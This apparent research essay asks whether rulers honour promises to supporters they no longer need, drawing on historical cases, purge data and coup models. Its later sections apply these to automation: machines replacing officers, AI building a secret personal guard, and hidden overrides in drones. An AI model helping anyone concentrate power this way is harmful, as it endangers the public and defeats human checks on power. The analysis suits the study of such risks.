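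Patel also said that independent India was honouring older British commitments to rulers who had helped build the empire, although India had never needed those rulers' help and had just freed itself from that empire. This may be the clearest example of a government paying people who were of no use to it. But Patel gave no names or sums, and he was trying to win support for the purses. The princes were also watching how the new government treated old obligations, which may have given it a reason to pay. The samurai bonds are a better-documented case of a government paying an unneeded group in full for decades.

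India paid the purses for about 22 years. By 1968 the upper house, the Rajya Sabha (1968), was debating private bills to abolish the guarantee, and in September 1970 the government introduced its own constitutional amendment. The lower house passed it, but on 5 September it fell short of the required two-thirds majority in the upper house. A few hours later the president signed an order withdrawing recognition from every ruler, which would have ended the purses without an amendment.

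The government told the Supreme Court that the purses were a kind of political pension, which it could change as policy required. On 15 December 1970 nine of the eleven judges ruled against the government. Shah (1970), in *H. H. Maharajadhiraja Madhav Rao Jiwaji ... vs Union Of India*, wrote for seven of them that the president had the power to recognise rulers in order to maintain the constitution's arrangements, and could not use it to destroy them.

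The princes' court victory lasted a year and 13 days. Indira Gandhi's party won a large majority in the election of March 1971, and her government then amended the constitution to end all rights to a privy purse. The amendment received the president's assent on 28 December. The co-ruler of Kurundwad challenged it, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1993, remarking that "a moral obligation cannot be converted into a legal obligation".

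The constitution had protected the princes for as long as their opponents lacked the votes to change it. At 6 per cent interest, 22 years of payments are worth about 72 per cent as much as equal payments that continue for ever, and a larger share if the payments were going to shrink anyway. The American officers' late pensions were worth far less, even though Congress was eventually generous and India eventually broke its word. The timing of a broken promise therefore matters to a supporter, as well as whether it is broken at all.

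The declared purpose of the amendment abolishing the purses was an egalitarian society, and the judges in 1993 saw no legitimate case for keeping princely privileges. Saving money is a weaker explanation, since the purses were already small and falling. Many Americans had likewise disliked giving officers pensions for life. People who inherit a promise may break it on grounds of conscience if they think the privilege itself is unjust. Concern for its reputation also gave India little reason to keep the promise, because by 1971 it had no more princes to persuade.

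### Supporters whom the ruler feared

The Janissaries were the Ottoman sultan's salaried infantry and played a large part in Ottoman victories from the fifteenth to the seventeenth century. By the late eighteenth century they had settled in the cities and were no longer an elite force, but sultans still paid them because they could overthrow a sultan who tried to replace them. In 1807 they helped depose Selim III, who had created a rival army. The following year they killed the grand vizier (chief minister) of the new sultan, Mahmud II, and made Mahmud abandon a similar project.

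The Janissaries' bargain had survived long after their usefulness in war declined. Mahmud's later behaviour suggests that rulers had kept it out of fear rather than habit or honour. He spent years strengthening the artillery, which had sided with the Janissaries in 1808. By 1826 the artillery had more than 14,000 men on its rolls and better pay. According to one later account, he also removed the Janissaries' best officers, whom he befriended, and left the stupid ones in command. Historians disagree about how early he planned to destroy the corps.

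Mahmud II was still making concessions to the Janissaries in 1821. With a revolt under way in Greece, he let their officers sit in the imperial council, a request he had refused since 1808. This was full power-sharing, and it lasted about two years. On 15 June 1826 the Janissaries rebelled against another military reform, and this time the gunners refused to join them. Artillery set fire to the barracks, and according to one contemporary the fighting lasted 41 minutes. Mahmud abolished the corps within two days.

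In those two days the grand vizier questioned nearly 200 Janissaries, and his men then took them to an executioner in a cellar under a mosque. The government also seized the regiments' property, the subject of a chapter in *Halcyon Days XII (2025)*, a collection of studies on the corps. But Sunar (2022), in *Chasing Janissary Ghosts*, describes how the new army at first admitted some former Janissaries, partly to pacify them. Its commander, who had once commanded the Janissaries, checked applicants' pay-tickets.

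The punishment continued after the danger had passed. In October 1826 the government arrested 29 people over an alleged plot to revive the Janissary corps, and after a manhunt it expelled about 800 people from Istanbul. Sunar finds no substantial basis for the plots that officials reported up to 1830. Mahmud believed almost any accusation, so ministers protected their careers by appearing more vigilant than he was. As late as 1833, the official newspaper printed a judge's report that two dead Janissaries had returned as vampires.

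Sunar's findings suggest that a former supporter, such as a general, may remain at risk for some time after becoming harmless, because the ruler may be slow to recognize the change. The Janissaries could not have restored themselves after June 1826, but the sultan went on treating them as dangerous for at least four more years. He had feared them for 18 years, and his officials benefited from that fear.

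Stalin's colleagues on the Politburo are harder to assess because they helped make the main decisions by custom, and nobody wrote down what he owed them. Until the mid-1930s, a leading Bolshevik who lost a struggle with him usually lost his office and sometimes his freedom, but kept his life. That changed with the purges of 1936–38. Boix and Svolik judge that Stalin was by then too strong to remove. In 1939 he had Stanislav Kosior and Vlas Chubar, both full members of the Politburo, shot.

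To check that Stalin's power was the cause, Boix and Svolik look at two moments when something outside the leadership shifted the balance. The first was the Second World War, whose demands gave his associates back some control over their departments. As soon as the war ended, he made a series of personal attacks on them to restore his dominance. Nikolai Voznesensky, who had run economic planning during the war, was among those he had shot in 1950. The second was the decline of Stalin's health, when his colleagues met regularly without him.

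The wartime episode comes closest to a controlled test of the collapse argument, because Stalin dealt with many of the same men as their usefulness to him rose and fell. They gained autonomy when he needed them and lost it when he no longer did. Two such episodes are still weak evidence. War changed much else in Soviet government, and Stalin may have attacked his colleagues partly because the war had made them popular, not only because he could spare them.

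Events after Stalin's death in 1953 fit the same explanation. Collective leadership returned, and in 1957 several leaders tried and failed to remove Nikita Khrushchev. He sent Vyacheslav Molotov to Mongolia as ambassador and Georgy Malenkov to run a power station. When his colleagues did remove Khrushchev in 1964, they gave him a pension. The party's written rules had not protected Kosior, and they were not obviously stronger in 1957. But the survivors had learned what killing one another led to, and no leader was yet strong enough to ignore the rest.

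### Citizens who are paid without a way to insist

The rulers of the Gulf oil monarchies keep a promise of public employment that nobody can formally enforce. Meng and colleagues cite research that describes the bargain in countries such as Saudi Arabia as well-paid government jobs in return for staying out of organised politics. The rulers get most of their income from oil and can hire foreigners, so they need their citizens' taxes and labour much less than most governments do. The arrangement has nevertheless lasted since the oil boom of the 1970s, longer than India paid its princes.

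Oil wealth makes the promise affordable, which supports the argument that rich rulers keep promises because the cost matters little to them. But the payments also depend on the threat of unrest. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in early 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and other benefits. In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, the government cut civil servants' allowances, and about seven months later the king restored them. Citizens without parties or a strong legislature can still protest in large numbers, and a ruler who fears that has a reason to pay them.

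The Gulf states therefore show that a weak, unorganised threat may be enough to keep a ruler paying when he is rich and the payments are customary. They do not show that he will pay people who are completely powerless. If surveillance made mass protest impossible, the two explanations would lead to different outcomes. A ruler who paid because it cost him little would continue, while one who paid out of fear would begin to cut the payments.

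### Why some promises lasted

| Group | What they expected | When they lost their hold | How long the promise then lasted | What they received in the end | What the case favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samurai, as stipend holders | Hereditary income | From 1873, with conscription | 3 years | Bonds paying from a quarter to nearly all of the old income | Promises need a threat |
| Samurai, as bondholders | Interest, and repayment within 30 years | 1877, with the defeat of their revolt | 29 years, until the last repayment | Full repayment, less inflation | Reputation with lenders |
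| Continental Army officers | Half-pay for life | 1783, as the army went home | Congress had already replaced it | Securities that many sold cheaply, then pensions for survivors from 1828 | Threat at first, gratitude later |
| India's princes | Yearly payments and titles | 1948–50, as they handed over their states | About 22 years | No payments after 1971 | Law, until the law changed |
| Janissaries | Pay and standing | June 1826 | Not at all | Death or exile for many, places in the new army for some | Promises need a threat |
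| Stalin's colleagues | A share in decisions, and their lives | By 1936–38 | Not at all | Execution for some, insecure office for others | Promises need a threat |
| Gulf citizens | Government jobs | Never had more than a weak one | About 50 years so far | Jobs and benefits, with occasional cuts | Wealth, with some fear of unrest |

No ruler in the table went on sharing power with a group after it had lost its leverage. The only promises that lasted were promises of money or rank. The princes kept their purses for 22 years but never got back their armies or their treasuries. Ending a payment or a general's command saves money, but ending the command also removes a danger, so a ruler has more reason to do it. An officer who is replaced is therefore likely to lose his authority before his salary.

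The groups that suffered violence had recently been able to overthrow the ruler, and they lived close to him. The princes and the American officers had given up that ability by agreement before their governments let them down, and they lost income but not their lives. The samurai fall in between, since most of them took the bonds but the government sent an army against those who rebelled in 1877. Supporters may be safer if they give up their power openly, on agreed terms, than if they are weakening and the ruler has to guess how strong they still are. Regime type could also explain this, since the United States and India had elected governments and courts, while Mahmud and Stalin answered to nobody.

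Promises seem more likely to be kept when they are cheap, but low cost is not enough. India's purses cost little, yet Parliament ended them because voters and legislators objected to what they stood for. Japan's government paid its bonds even though they cost a great deal. The 1828 pensions were both cheap and popular. Elected governments did not reliably treat former supporters better than autocracies did, as the Gulf shows, but the people they disappointed were left alive and able to sue.

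Formal debt has the best record of the promises here. The samurai lost their stipends and the American officers lost their half-pay, but both governments eventually honoured the debt they had issued instead. India's princes had a constitutional guarantee of their purses, which is more solemn than a bond. But they could not sell a purse to a bank or a foreign investor, so few other people lost anything when the purses ended. This suggests that supporters would do better to ask for promises that many other people will come to own.

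### How far the cases can be trusted

The seven cases in the table are too few to separate these explanations, particularly as several usually operate together. The cases were also chosen in hindsight. Historians write about the Janissaries because their end was spectacular, and about India's princes because they went to court. A government that quietly paid its redundant officials until the last of them died would have left little except account books, so kept promises are probably more common than they are in the table. The table may also miss broken promises, because nobody may have recorded a breach when a ruler slowly let salaries fall behind prices.

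Deciding when a group lost its hold over the ruler also takes judgement. The samurai could still raise an army four years after conscription began, so one could say that the government cut their stipends while they were still a threat, and offered the bonds as a compromise to reduce that threat. On that reading, the case is even stronger evidence that threats matter, because the samurai got bonds while they could still fight, and the government would have had less reason to offer such terms after 1877. The later payments would still need another explanation.

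A more serious difficulty is that all of these rulers still needed people. Japan's government replaced samurai with conscripts, and Mahmud replaced Janissaries with gunners and recruits. Indira Gandhi needed a two-thirds majority in both houses of Parliament. Each group lost its leverage because other people took its place or turned against it, and those people had expectations of their own. Gunners who saw what happened to the Janissaries could reasonably have wondered whether their own pay was secure.

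Rulers with automated forces might no longer have that audience to reassure, so the kept promises probably make the future look better than it would be. Japan honoured its bonds while it needed banks and lenders, and Patel defended the purses while he needed the princes' confidence. The killings may make the future look worse than it would be. Mahmud had seen Janissaries besiege his palace, and Stalin had colleagues who might have replaced him, but a ruler with reliable machines would not necessarily have such fears.

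## What data on dictatorships show about strong rulers and their allies

Measuring how often rulers turn on their allies takes more than a few famous cases. Political scientists have collected records on hundreds of dictators, including many obscure ones. If the collapse argument is right, these records should show rulers sharing less power and removing more allies as the allies lose the ability to punish them.

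Researchers cannot observe the balance of power inside a regime directly, so they infer it from signs such as how the country earns its money, how long the ruler has lasted, how likely a coup seems, or whether an ally helped found the regime. Their results depend a good deal on which sign they choose.

### Rulers with and without a legislature

Boix and Svolik tested their model on legislatures. Most dictatorships since 1950 have had a legislature or at least one party, and the share with a legislature fell below 60 per cent only in the mid-1970s. The model predicts that a legislature will disappear when power shifts sharply towards the ruler. They used two stand-ins for shifts in power. One was export concentration, or how far a country relies on selling a few products, since a ruler who controls the only oilfield needs local notables less. The other was the end of the Cold War, which deprived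 many dictators of a foreign patron's money and weapons. Both were related to the existence of legislatures in the direction the model predicts.

Neither proxy measures only power. After the Cold War, foreign donors pressed dictators to hold elections, and a ruler could open a parliament to please them without giving his allies anything. Over the same period, the number of dictatorships dominated by one man rose steadily. If legislatures and one-man rule can spread together, a legislature is weak evidence that a ruler shares power, just as the Politburo's unchanged rules were weak evidence of power-sharing under Stalin.

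Boix and Svolik also found that leaders who governed through such institutions lasted longer and were less likely to lose power in an economic downturn. This fits their model, but rulers who already feel safe may also be more willing to tolerate a parliament.

Meng's 2020 book, *Constraining Dictatorship*, examines posts and rules that give allies a hold on the state, such as a separate minister of defence or a constitutional order of succession, in 46 countries in sub-Saharan Africa between 1960 and 2010. She found that weak rulers who accepted such constraints faced fewer coup attempts and stayed in office longer than weak rulers who did not. This is better evidence that institutions bind a ruler when they change who holds power. But she classified rulers by how strong they were when they took office. Automation would strengthen a ruler who had already made his promises, so her comparison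 is less informative about what he would do next.

### Established autocrats

In Svolik's account, a ruler gains power over his allies in small steps. He takes a little more than his share, and because his allies aren't sure that he has, a coup seems too dangerous to them. If he gets away with this often enough, he becomes an established autocrat, whom his allies can no longer threaten with a coup.

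In Svolik's data on leaders between 1946 and 2008, coups become less likely the longer a dictator has been in office, as this account predicts. But the average risk could fall without any ruler growing stronger. If half of all new dictators faced a constant 20 per cent chance of a coup each year and the other half a constant 2 per cent, the average risk would be 11 per cent in the first year. After ten years, coups would have removed most of the vulnerable rulers, and the average risk for those who remained would be about 4 per cent.

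It is also hard to tell whether a ruler is established until he dies in office. Omar al-Bashir's own generals removed him during mass protests in 2019, after he had ruled Sudan for almost 30 years and would have ranked among the world's safest dictators by time in office.

### When rulers purge their officers

A purge here means that a ruler dismisses, demotes or replaces powerful people to weaken them. Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues that a purge when a coup seems likely may set off the coup the ruler fears, although many scholars have expected rulers to purge at such times. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. The army refused to follow the replacement and took over the government within 17 hours.

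Secrecy, which is central to Svolik's account, cannot explain how other rulers avoid this fate, because many purges are public. Saddam Hussein had the names of suspect officers read out in front of their colleagues. Sudduth argues instead that rulers strike when officers are weak but likely to recover. Suppose control of the state is worth 100 and a coup destroys a fifth of that, leaving the winner 80. If a coup next year would have an even chance of success, officers can demand 40 next year for not attempting one. The table applies Sudduth's model to three situations.

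| Chance of a successful coup this year | Chance next year, without a purge | What happens | What officers can demand next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | The ruler purges until next year's chance is only 20% | 16 instead of 40 |
| 20% | 20% | No purge | 16 |
| 50% | 20% | Officers attempt a coup at once | Nothing to bargain over |

In the first row, the officers put up with the purge because a coup now would also be worth only 16 to them. The ruler gains 24, so he goes ahead if the purge costs him less than that. In the second row, the officers would do better in a coup than under any purge, so he leaves them alone and pays them little.

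Officers who are permanently losing their work to machines are not in the first row, because they do not expect to recover. If the machines have already arrived, the officers are in the second row, losing money but keeping their posts. If the machines are still on their way, the officers are in the third. Sudduth notes that a ruler might buy off officers who are strong only for the moment, but that bargaining breaks down if a large, rapid shift in power is coming.

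Sudduth tested the argument by using news reports to record purges of military and security officials under 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. Purges took place in 320 of 3,200 leader-years, each of which is one year of one leader's rule. The best evidence comes from rulers who had just taken power by coup. Their success shows that many armed men support them, so potential plotters hesitate. Compared with other dictators, these rulers were less likely to fall to a coup for about their first three years and more likely to purge for about their first six.

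The pattern held when Sudduth left out purges of people tied to the previous government, so these rulers were also removing men who had helped them. Gaafar Nimeiry took power in Sudan in 1969 and within months dismissed three of the officers who had put him there. One of them, Major el Atta, attempted a coup, but other officers would not join him and he was executed.

Londregan and Poole found in 1990 that a successful coup raises the chance of another for up to six years, which seems to contradict this. Both findings could be right if countries that have had one coup are prone to more, but a ruler who has just seized power is safe for a short time. Sudduth estimates that this ruler's risk starts low but climbs quickly.

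Sudduth also estimated each leader's yearly risk of a coup and compared it with what was normal for his country. When the risk was below normal, purges were more likely and reached higher ranks. For each rise of one percentage point in the risk of a coup, the odds of a more severe purge fall by about 9 per cent. Sudduth reports a much larger effect, with the odds multiplied by 0.0001, because that figure is for a one-unit rise, from a coup being impossible to its being certain.

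Even that estimate needs care, because Sudduth calculated the risk from facts such as the ruler's time in office, the country's wealth and its military budget, any of which might affect purges directly. A purge may also have caused the low risk. Sudduth had to leave out North Korea, East Germany and several other countries for lack of information, so some of the most closed dictatorships are missing.

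Sudduth counted a dismissal as a purge only if the officer was a popular rival, had opposed the ruler's policies, or was suspected of plotting. Retiring a loyal general only to save his salary would not count. The data can therefore show what rulers do to officers they fear, but not how often they drop officers they no longer need.

### Which allies rulers remove

Goldring and Matthews (2021), in *To Purge or Not to Purge?*, traced 572 individual members of 16 ruling bodies, such as politburos, juntas and cabinets, between 1922 and 2020. Rulers purged 32 per cent of those who had been members from the regime's first day (46 of 145) and 11 per cent of those who joined later (45 of 427). The gap remained after adjustment for age, career and type of regime.

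They attribute this to the founders' power. A founder bargained for his post when the ruler badly needed him, filled his ministry with his own people, and knew the other founders well enough to plot with them. Although the strongest allies did worst, this isn't clear evidence against the collapse argument, because founder status reflects a man's power at the start, not how much he had left when the ruler dismissed him. If rulers waited for their strongest allies to weaken before dismissing them, the figures would look the same.

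Founders who fell were also executed less often than later arrivals, at two of 46 compared with 20 of 45. Half of the fallen founders went to prison. Goldring and Matthews think rulers avoided turning well-connected men into martyrs. If they are right, an ally's remaining friends protected him even after he lost his post, and a ruler with less to fear from those friends would have less reason to spare him.

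The study's sample was not random, and 160 of its 572 people came from the Soviet Politburo, but the main result held when each ruling body was dropped in turn. The study found little sign that purges of founders clustered in the early years, whereas Sudduth found an early peak after coups. The samples may explain the difference, since Sudduth counted only military and security officials, while many of the founders were civilians in party regimes.

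In another study, *Brothers in Arms No Longer* (2023), Goldring and Matthews looked only at regimes that began with a coup and recorded what happened to 289 members of 32 ruling bodies between 1948 and 2000.

| Purged by the ruler | Leading plotters in the founding coup | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Military and security men | 14 of 82 (17%) | 4 of 114 (4%) |
| Civilians | 1 of 9 (11%) | 12 of 84 (14%) |

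Having led the coup was dangerous for military and security men, because a man who has overthrown one ruler may overthrow another and has a strong claim to a share of power. In Chile after the 1973 coup, the heads of the armed services agreed to make decisions unanimously and rotate the chairmanship. Augusto Pinochet, the army chief, kept the chairmanship and pushed the others into majority voting. He expelled the air force chief, Gustavo Leigh, who had resisted him.

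However, the label does not always identify the real threat. Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr took power in Iraq in 1968 with two other leading plotters and removed them both within a few years. He kept Saddam Hussein, who had played only a small part in the coup and who forced him out in 1979.

The right-hand column is more relevant to dispensability. Officers who had not led the coup were purged about a quarter as often as civilians who had not. Goldring and Matthews attribute this to the officers' usefulness, because a ruler who dismisses them is more exposed to protesters and foreign enemies. If they are right, a machine that could do an officer's work would leave him no better protected than a civilian colleague. But the ruler may instead have spared officers because they had guns and he feared retaliation. The estimate is also imprecise, since the whole study contains 31 purges, and four more among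 the 114 officers would have doubled their rate. In their earlier and broader sample, Goldring and Matthews found no clear difference between military and civilian members.

### Purges from strength and purges from fear

Dictators often purge after a failed coup. Bokobza and colleagues, whose 2022 study Goldring and Matthews summarise, found that rulers are then most likely to dismiss senior ministers and those in strategic posts such as defence, and to keep loyal veterans. *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, the doctoral thesis of Koga (later Sudduth), suggests a reason other than fear. A failed coup shows everyone how much support the ruler has, so further plotting becomes harder for a while and he can purge safely.

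Both explanations predict a purge after a failed coup, so counting such purges cannot distinguish them. Plots discovered before anyone acted would be a better test because they would alarm the ruler without showing that he could win a fight, though rulers also invent plots.

The two motives may be compatible. In Sudduth's model, a ruler purges his officers while they are weak because he fears they will threaten him later. This matters for automation because a ruler who never expected his officers to recover could purge them safely but would lack that reason to do so.

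To compare strong and weak rulers, researchers often use a score developed by Joseph Wright for how far power rests with one man. *Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize* lists its eight components, which include personal control of the security services, promotion for loyalty, and purges of the military. Using the score to show that dominant rulers purge more would therefore partly compare purges with themselves. The appendix addresses this by examining the components one at a time. Goldring and Matthews controlled for the whole score in their 2023 study, which makes their estimates a little harder to interpret.

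Lesser punishments are even harder to classify. Baturo and Olar point out that when dictators promote, demote, shuffle or reappoint officials, it is not always clear which moves are rewards, and that researchers sometimes lump purges and reshuffles together. In 1978 Babrak Karmal, the second-in-command of Afghanistan's ruling party, lost his seat on its top body and was sent to Prague as ambassador. Goldring and Matthews did not count this as a purge because he stayed on the party's Central Committee. A general who kept his title and office but lost his troops would probably not count either.

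### How far the trends could be extended

Like the rulers in the historical cases, every ruler in these studies needed some people. Some dictators had an estimated coup risk close to zero in some years, so the records do show how rulers behave when nobody is likely to overthrow them soon. But even in those years they needed soldiers to guard the border and officials to collect taxes. None of the studies measures how much a ruler would have lost if such people had refused to work, which is the quantity that decides whether promises hold in Myerson's model.

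The models predict that weaker allies will receive less money, but the data don't measure pay. They cover only whether allies kept their posts and whether the regime had a legislature. In these data, a ruler who halved his generals' income but left them in office would look the same as one who kept his promises.

The data also end too early to show the effects of artificial intelligence. Sudduth's end in 2003, and those in the study of coup regimes end in 2000. Of the 16 ruling bodies in the broader study, only those of China, Mozambique and the United Arab Emirates lasted beyond 2003. Anastasopoulos and Lian's evidence from Iran and China is about protesters, and no study appears to compare how rulers with and without AI surveillance treat their own officers.

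Rulers tend to purge dangerous allies while those allies are weak, and they might reasonably be expected to do the same in the early stages of automation. Officers would then be less able to organise a coup but might still recover, for instance if the machines proved unreliable, so the ruler would have reason to act first. The change would probably be modest. By Sudduth's estimate, if a ruler's yearly risk of a coup fell by two percentage points, purges would occur in about 12 years in 100 instead of about 10. Officers who were no longer useful might also lose the advantage they have had over civilians in regimes founded by coups, though that guess rests on very few purges.

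The same trend cannot safely be extended to a ruler who needed no officers, because the purges in these records were mostly attacks on people whom the ruler had reason to fear. Without that fear, he could purge less often while his promises became worthless, since he could let his generals keep their ranks but stop paying them.

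## What supporters can do if they see the change coming

A ruler cannot replace his army, police and ministries overnight. For some years his officers and officials would still be able to hurt him, but they would know they were about to lose that power. In that time they could keep collecting their salaries, overthrow him before the machines protected him, or make him hand over something they could keep once he stopped needing them.

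### A bargain with a known end

Suppose a group of officers receives 3 a period and values next period's payoffs at 0.9 of today's. A coup would have a 0.3 chance of bringing them 6 a period forever, and if it failed they would get nothing. If the current bargain lasts forever, it is worth 3/(1 − 0.9), or 30, while a coup is worth 0.3 × 60, or 18, so they stay loyal.

Suppose the supporters learn that machines will take over their work on a certain date, and that the ruler will stop paying them then. With n payments left, the bargain is worth 30(1 − 0.9ⁿ) to them.

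| Payments left | Value of staying loyal to the end | Value of a coup now |
|---|---|---|
| No end | 30.0 | 18 |
| 12 | 21.5 | 18 |
| 9 | 18.4 | 18 |
| 8 | 17.1 | 18 |
| 5 | 12.3 | 18 |

A coup becomes the officers' better choice when eight payments remain, even though the ruler has made every payment due so far. Stronger officers would reach that point sooner. It would come with 15 payments left if the officers' chance of success were 0.4, but with only four left if it were 0.2.

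The table leaves out a third option, which is to collect this period's 3 and revolt in the next. If the chance of success stays at 0.3, waiting is worth 3 + 0.9 × 18, or 19.2, compared with 18 for revolting now. The officers would therefore keep postponing the coup until the last period in which it could still work. They should act earlier only if they expect the chance to fall from 0.3 today to less than about 0.28 next period.

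If the machines arrived in batches, the officers' chance of a successful revolt would fall in steps. If it fell evenly to zero over eight periods or fewer, they would do best to revolt immediately. If it took nine or more, they would do best to stay loyal throughout, because at every stage their remaining pay would be worth more than their remaining chance of success. A ruler whose plans are public is therefore safer if he automates slowly and keeps paying the officers in full while the threat fades. If he cut their pay in step with their chance of success, they would revolt at some point however slowly he automated.

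The hardest change to manage is a sudden one that everybody expects. In the last period before it, the officers compare a payment of 3 with a coup worth 18. Suppose the ruler's total income is 10 a period, which is worth 100 to him if he keeps it forever. He would rather pay 18 to avoid the coup, since that leaves him 82, while a coup attempt leaves him an expected 70. But he has only 10 to spend in that period, and the officers would not believe a promise to pay the rest later. The coup happens even though both sides would prefer the deal. A ruler with savings or good credit could pay the full 18 and avoid the coup. Japan's government did something similar when it bought out the samurai with bonds.

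In a model that Meng and colleagues summarise, a new ruler starts out weak but will grow stronger unless others in the elite stop him. This gives them a reason to strike early and gives him a reason to share power before they do. If a ruler began buying machines after 30 years in office, his officers would be back in the position of a newcomer's rivals, and they would get their best terms before the first machines arrived.

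### Supporters who fear one another

An officer who expects to become dispensable still needs allies, but those allies may later turn on the officer. In the model in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, 2008), any group with more than half of the total power can remove everyone else, and the survivors can then turn on one another in the same way.

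Suppose the police chief has a power of 3, the army chief 4 and the ruler 5. The ruler and the army chief could together remove the police chief, but the ruler would then outweigh the army chief by 5 to 4 and could remove him too. The army chief foresees this and refuses to help, even if he feels no loyalty to the police chief, so all three keep their places.

The same fear protects the ruler. The two chiefs have a combined power of 7 against his 5, but the police chief will not join a coup because he knows the army chief would remove him afterwards. Machines that raise the ruler's power from 5 to 6 do not change this. Once his power passes 7, he outweighs them both and can remove them without anyone's help.

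Two chiefs of equal power would have less to fear from each other. If each had 4 units of power, neither could remove the other, and together they could remove a ruler with 5. The ruler therefore benefits from keeping his services unequal.

The model treats power as known and permanent, but a police chief who expected the ruler's power to pass 7 might join the army chief. He would probably still fall, but he might persuade the army chief to keep him, whereas he would certainly fall if he did nothing. People also do not always look as many steps ahead as the model assumes. The Ottoman gunners helped Mahmud destroy the Janissaries despite the risk that they would be next.

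Automation also weakens the protection the army chief gives the police chief by refusing to help remove him. That refusal works only because the ruler needs the army's help. If machines can remove the police chief instead, the army chief could protect him only by actively defending him, which is much riskier.

### Automating one service at a time

The ruler could exploit this by replacing the police, army and administration one at a time. Suppose each receives 1 a period and would get 2 a period after a successful coup. The chance of success is 0.3 if all three join, 0.15 if two do, and 0.03 if one acts alone. If machines were going to replace all three on the same day, then as that day approached, each would prefer a joint coup, worth 6 to it, to its last few payments.

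Now suppose machines replace the police after five periods, the army after ten and the administration after 15. The officials have 15 payments left, worth 7.9, so they will not risk them for a coup worth 6. Without the officials, a coup by the police and the army is worth only 3 to each. The army's ten remaining payments are worth 6.5, so it stays out as well. A coup by the police alone is worth 0.6, less than a single payment. Five periods later, the officials will not help the army either. None of the three services revolts, although all of them knew the timetable from the beginning.

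The result depends on the gaps between the dates. If the officials expected to be replaced within a year or two of the police, they would have little to lose by joining them. The result also assumes that the ruler keeps to his timetable, which the officials would have good reason to doubt once the police had been replaced.

### Speed and secrecy

A ruler who hid his preparations would not need to go slowly. At present, building a private army takes many people and a long time, so somebody notices. Forethought expects AI to remove this safeguard if it can both design weapons and manufacture them without human workers, because then nobody would be able to raise the alarm. It suggests, for example, that a head of state could misuse military procurement to build a personal guard.

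The ruler might only have to hide what the machines are for. Suppose the officers have one chance to stage a coup, and they see a delivery of armed drones. If the drones are meant for the frontier, the officers' bargain with the ruler has no end and is worth 30 to them. If the drones are meant to replace them in five periods, it is worth 12.3. A coup is worth 18, so the officers attempt one only if they are more than about 68 per cent sure that the drones are meant to replace them. A foreign war or a border dispute would help the ruler keep them less sure than that.

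But officers may remain dangerous after machines have replaced most of their men. According to Forethought, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Such small groups rely on the rest of the army staying out, so one loyal robot battalion that was sure to intervene would protect a ruler much better than a large army that might not.

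### Signing a deal while undermining it

A ruler might offer a deal to officers who threatened a coup. The officers would then face the Catch-22 of weak institutions, because the ruler might sabotage the deal after signing it. *Power sharing with weak institutions* (Powell 2024), the published version of the model behind this Catch-22, measures the weakness of institutions by how much a ruler gains from extra effort to undermine an agreement. In the model, when the two sides can reach an agreement, it shares more power if institutions are weak.

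For example, officers who value a coup at 18 will accept a deal with a one in ten chance of sabotage if it is worth 20 to them when the ruler honors it. If the chance is one in two, the deal has to be worth 36. But a larger concession gives the ruler more to gain from sabotage, so the officers ask for still more, and there may be no figure that satisfies both sides.

Automation would probably make it harder to detect a ruler sabotaging a power-sharing deal. A ruler who closes a parliament does it in public, but one who has promised his officers joint control of the drones could have an engineer add a hidden override on the day he signs. The officers might discover it only when they tried to refuse an order, and by then it would be too late to fight. They would therefore want to inspect the machines before giving anything up, and would probably need their own engineers to do it.

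### Guarantees that also arm the supporters

Guarantees backed by force also make a coup easier, because they raise the chance that the side receiving them would win a revolt. Paine (2024) calls this the threat-enhancing effect in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*. His example is Chad, where a 1979 agreement divided the presidency, the vice-presidency and the defence ministry among the three main warring parties. The defence minister used his troops to attack the government and had won by 1982.

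In Paine's model, total spoils are 1 a period, and a revolt destroys a fraction μ (mu) of them permanently. If sharing power raises the opposition's chance of winning a revolt to p, the ruler has to give the opposition as much as a revolt would bring it, and he keeps 1 − p(1 − μ). If he refuses and fights while its chance is still at a lower level, p₀, he can expect (1 − p₀)(1 − μ). Comparing the two, he shares power only if

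p − p₀ ≤ μ/(1 − μ)

If fighting destroys a fifth of the spoils, the ruler accepts a guarantee that raises his supporters' chance of winning by up to 25 percentage points. He would fight now rather than accept a stronger one, even though he may lose everything.

Machines might make fighting less destructive, which would limit the guarantees a ruler would accept. If a war between robot units destroyed only 5 per cent of the spoils, the ruler would refuse any guarantee that raised his supporters' chances of winning by more than about 5 percentage points. Less destructive fighting would also reduce the gains from a peaceful deal.

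Paine's formulas also show why officers would want a lasting guarantee rather than just a bigger salary. Without a guarantee, a ruler pays officers only when they can threaten him. Suppose they can do so in a fraction r of periods, and that he then gives them all the spoils. Starting from a period in which they are strong, they receive an average of 1 − 0.9(1 − r) of the spoils per period. A revolt that has a 0.3 chance of success and destroys a fifth of the spoils gives them an average of 0.24. If they expect to be strong in fewer than about one period in six, no salary alone can keep them loyal. This would be true of officers facing automation, because they would not expect their present strength to return.

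*The Instability of Power Sharing* is more pessimistic. In its three models, two players share power in a fixed ratio, and either can try to eliminate the other, as in a duel. A player would rather not attack under some conditions, but these never hold for both players at once, so at least one always has a reason to attack. A useful guarantee would have to make the players stronger in defence than in attack, which the models don't allow.

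### Payment in advance

The simplest way for supporters to avoid relying on a later promise is to take the money now, but money up front cannot keep them working for a ruler who will cheat them later. Myerson's absolute leader pays each new captain an advance, which shows the captain that the leader has not hired more captains than he will want to keep. The advance does not replace the captain's income after the battle, since only the prospect of that income can make him fight.

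A single payment works better for officers who are leaving. The ruler only wants them to go quietly, so the payment can replace the whole of the old promise. The timing is difficult, though. If he pays them 18 three periods before the machines are ready, they can keep it and still attempt a coup worth another 18. If he waits until the machines are ready, he has no reason to pay.

The ruler and the officers could exchange money for weapons in stages. With ten stages, the officers would hand over a tenth of their arsenal each time for 1.8, and neither side would risk much more than 1.8 at a time. But this works only if each tenth of the arsenal poses a tenth of the threat. If one battalion next to the palace matters more than all the others, whichever side goes first in the exchange for that battalion takes most of the risk.

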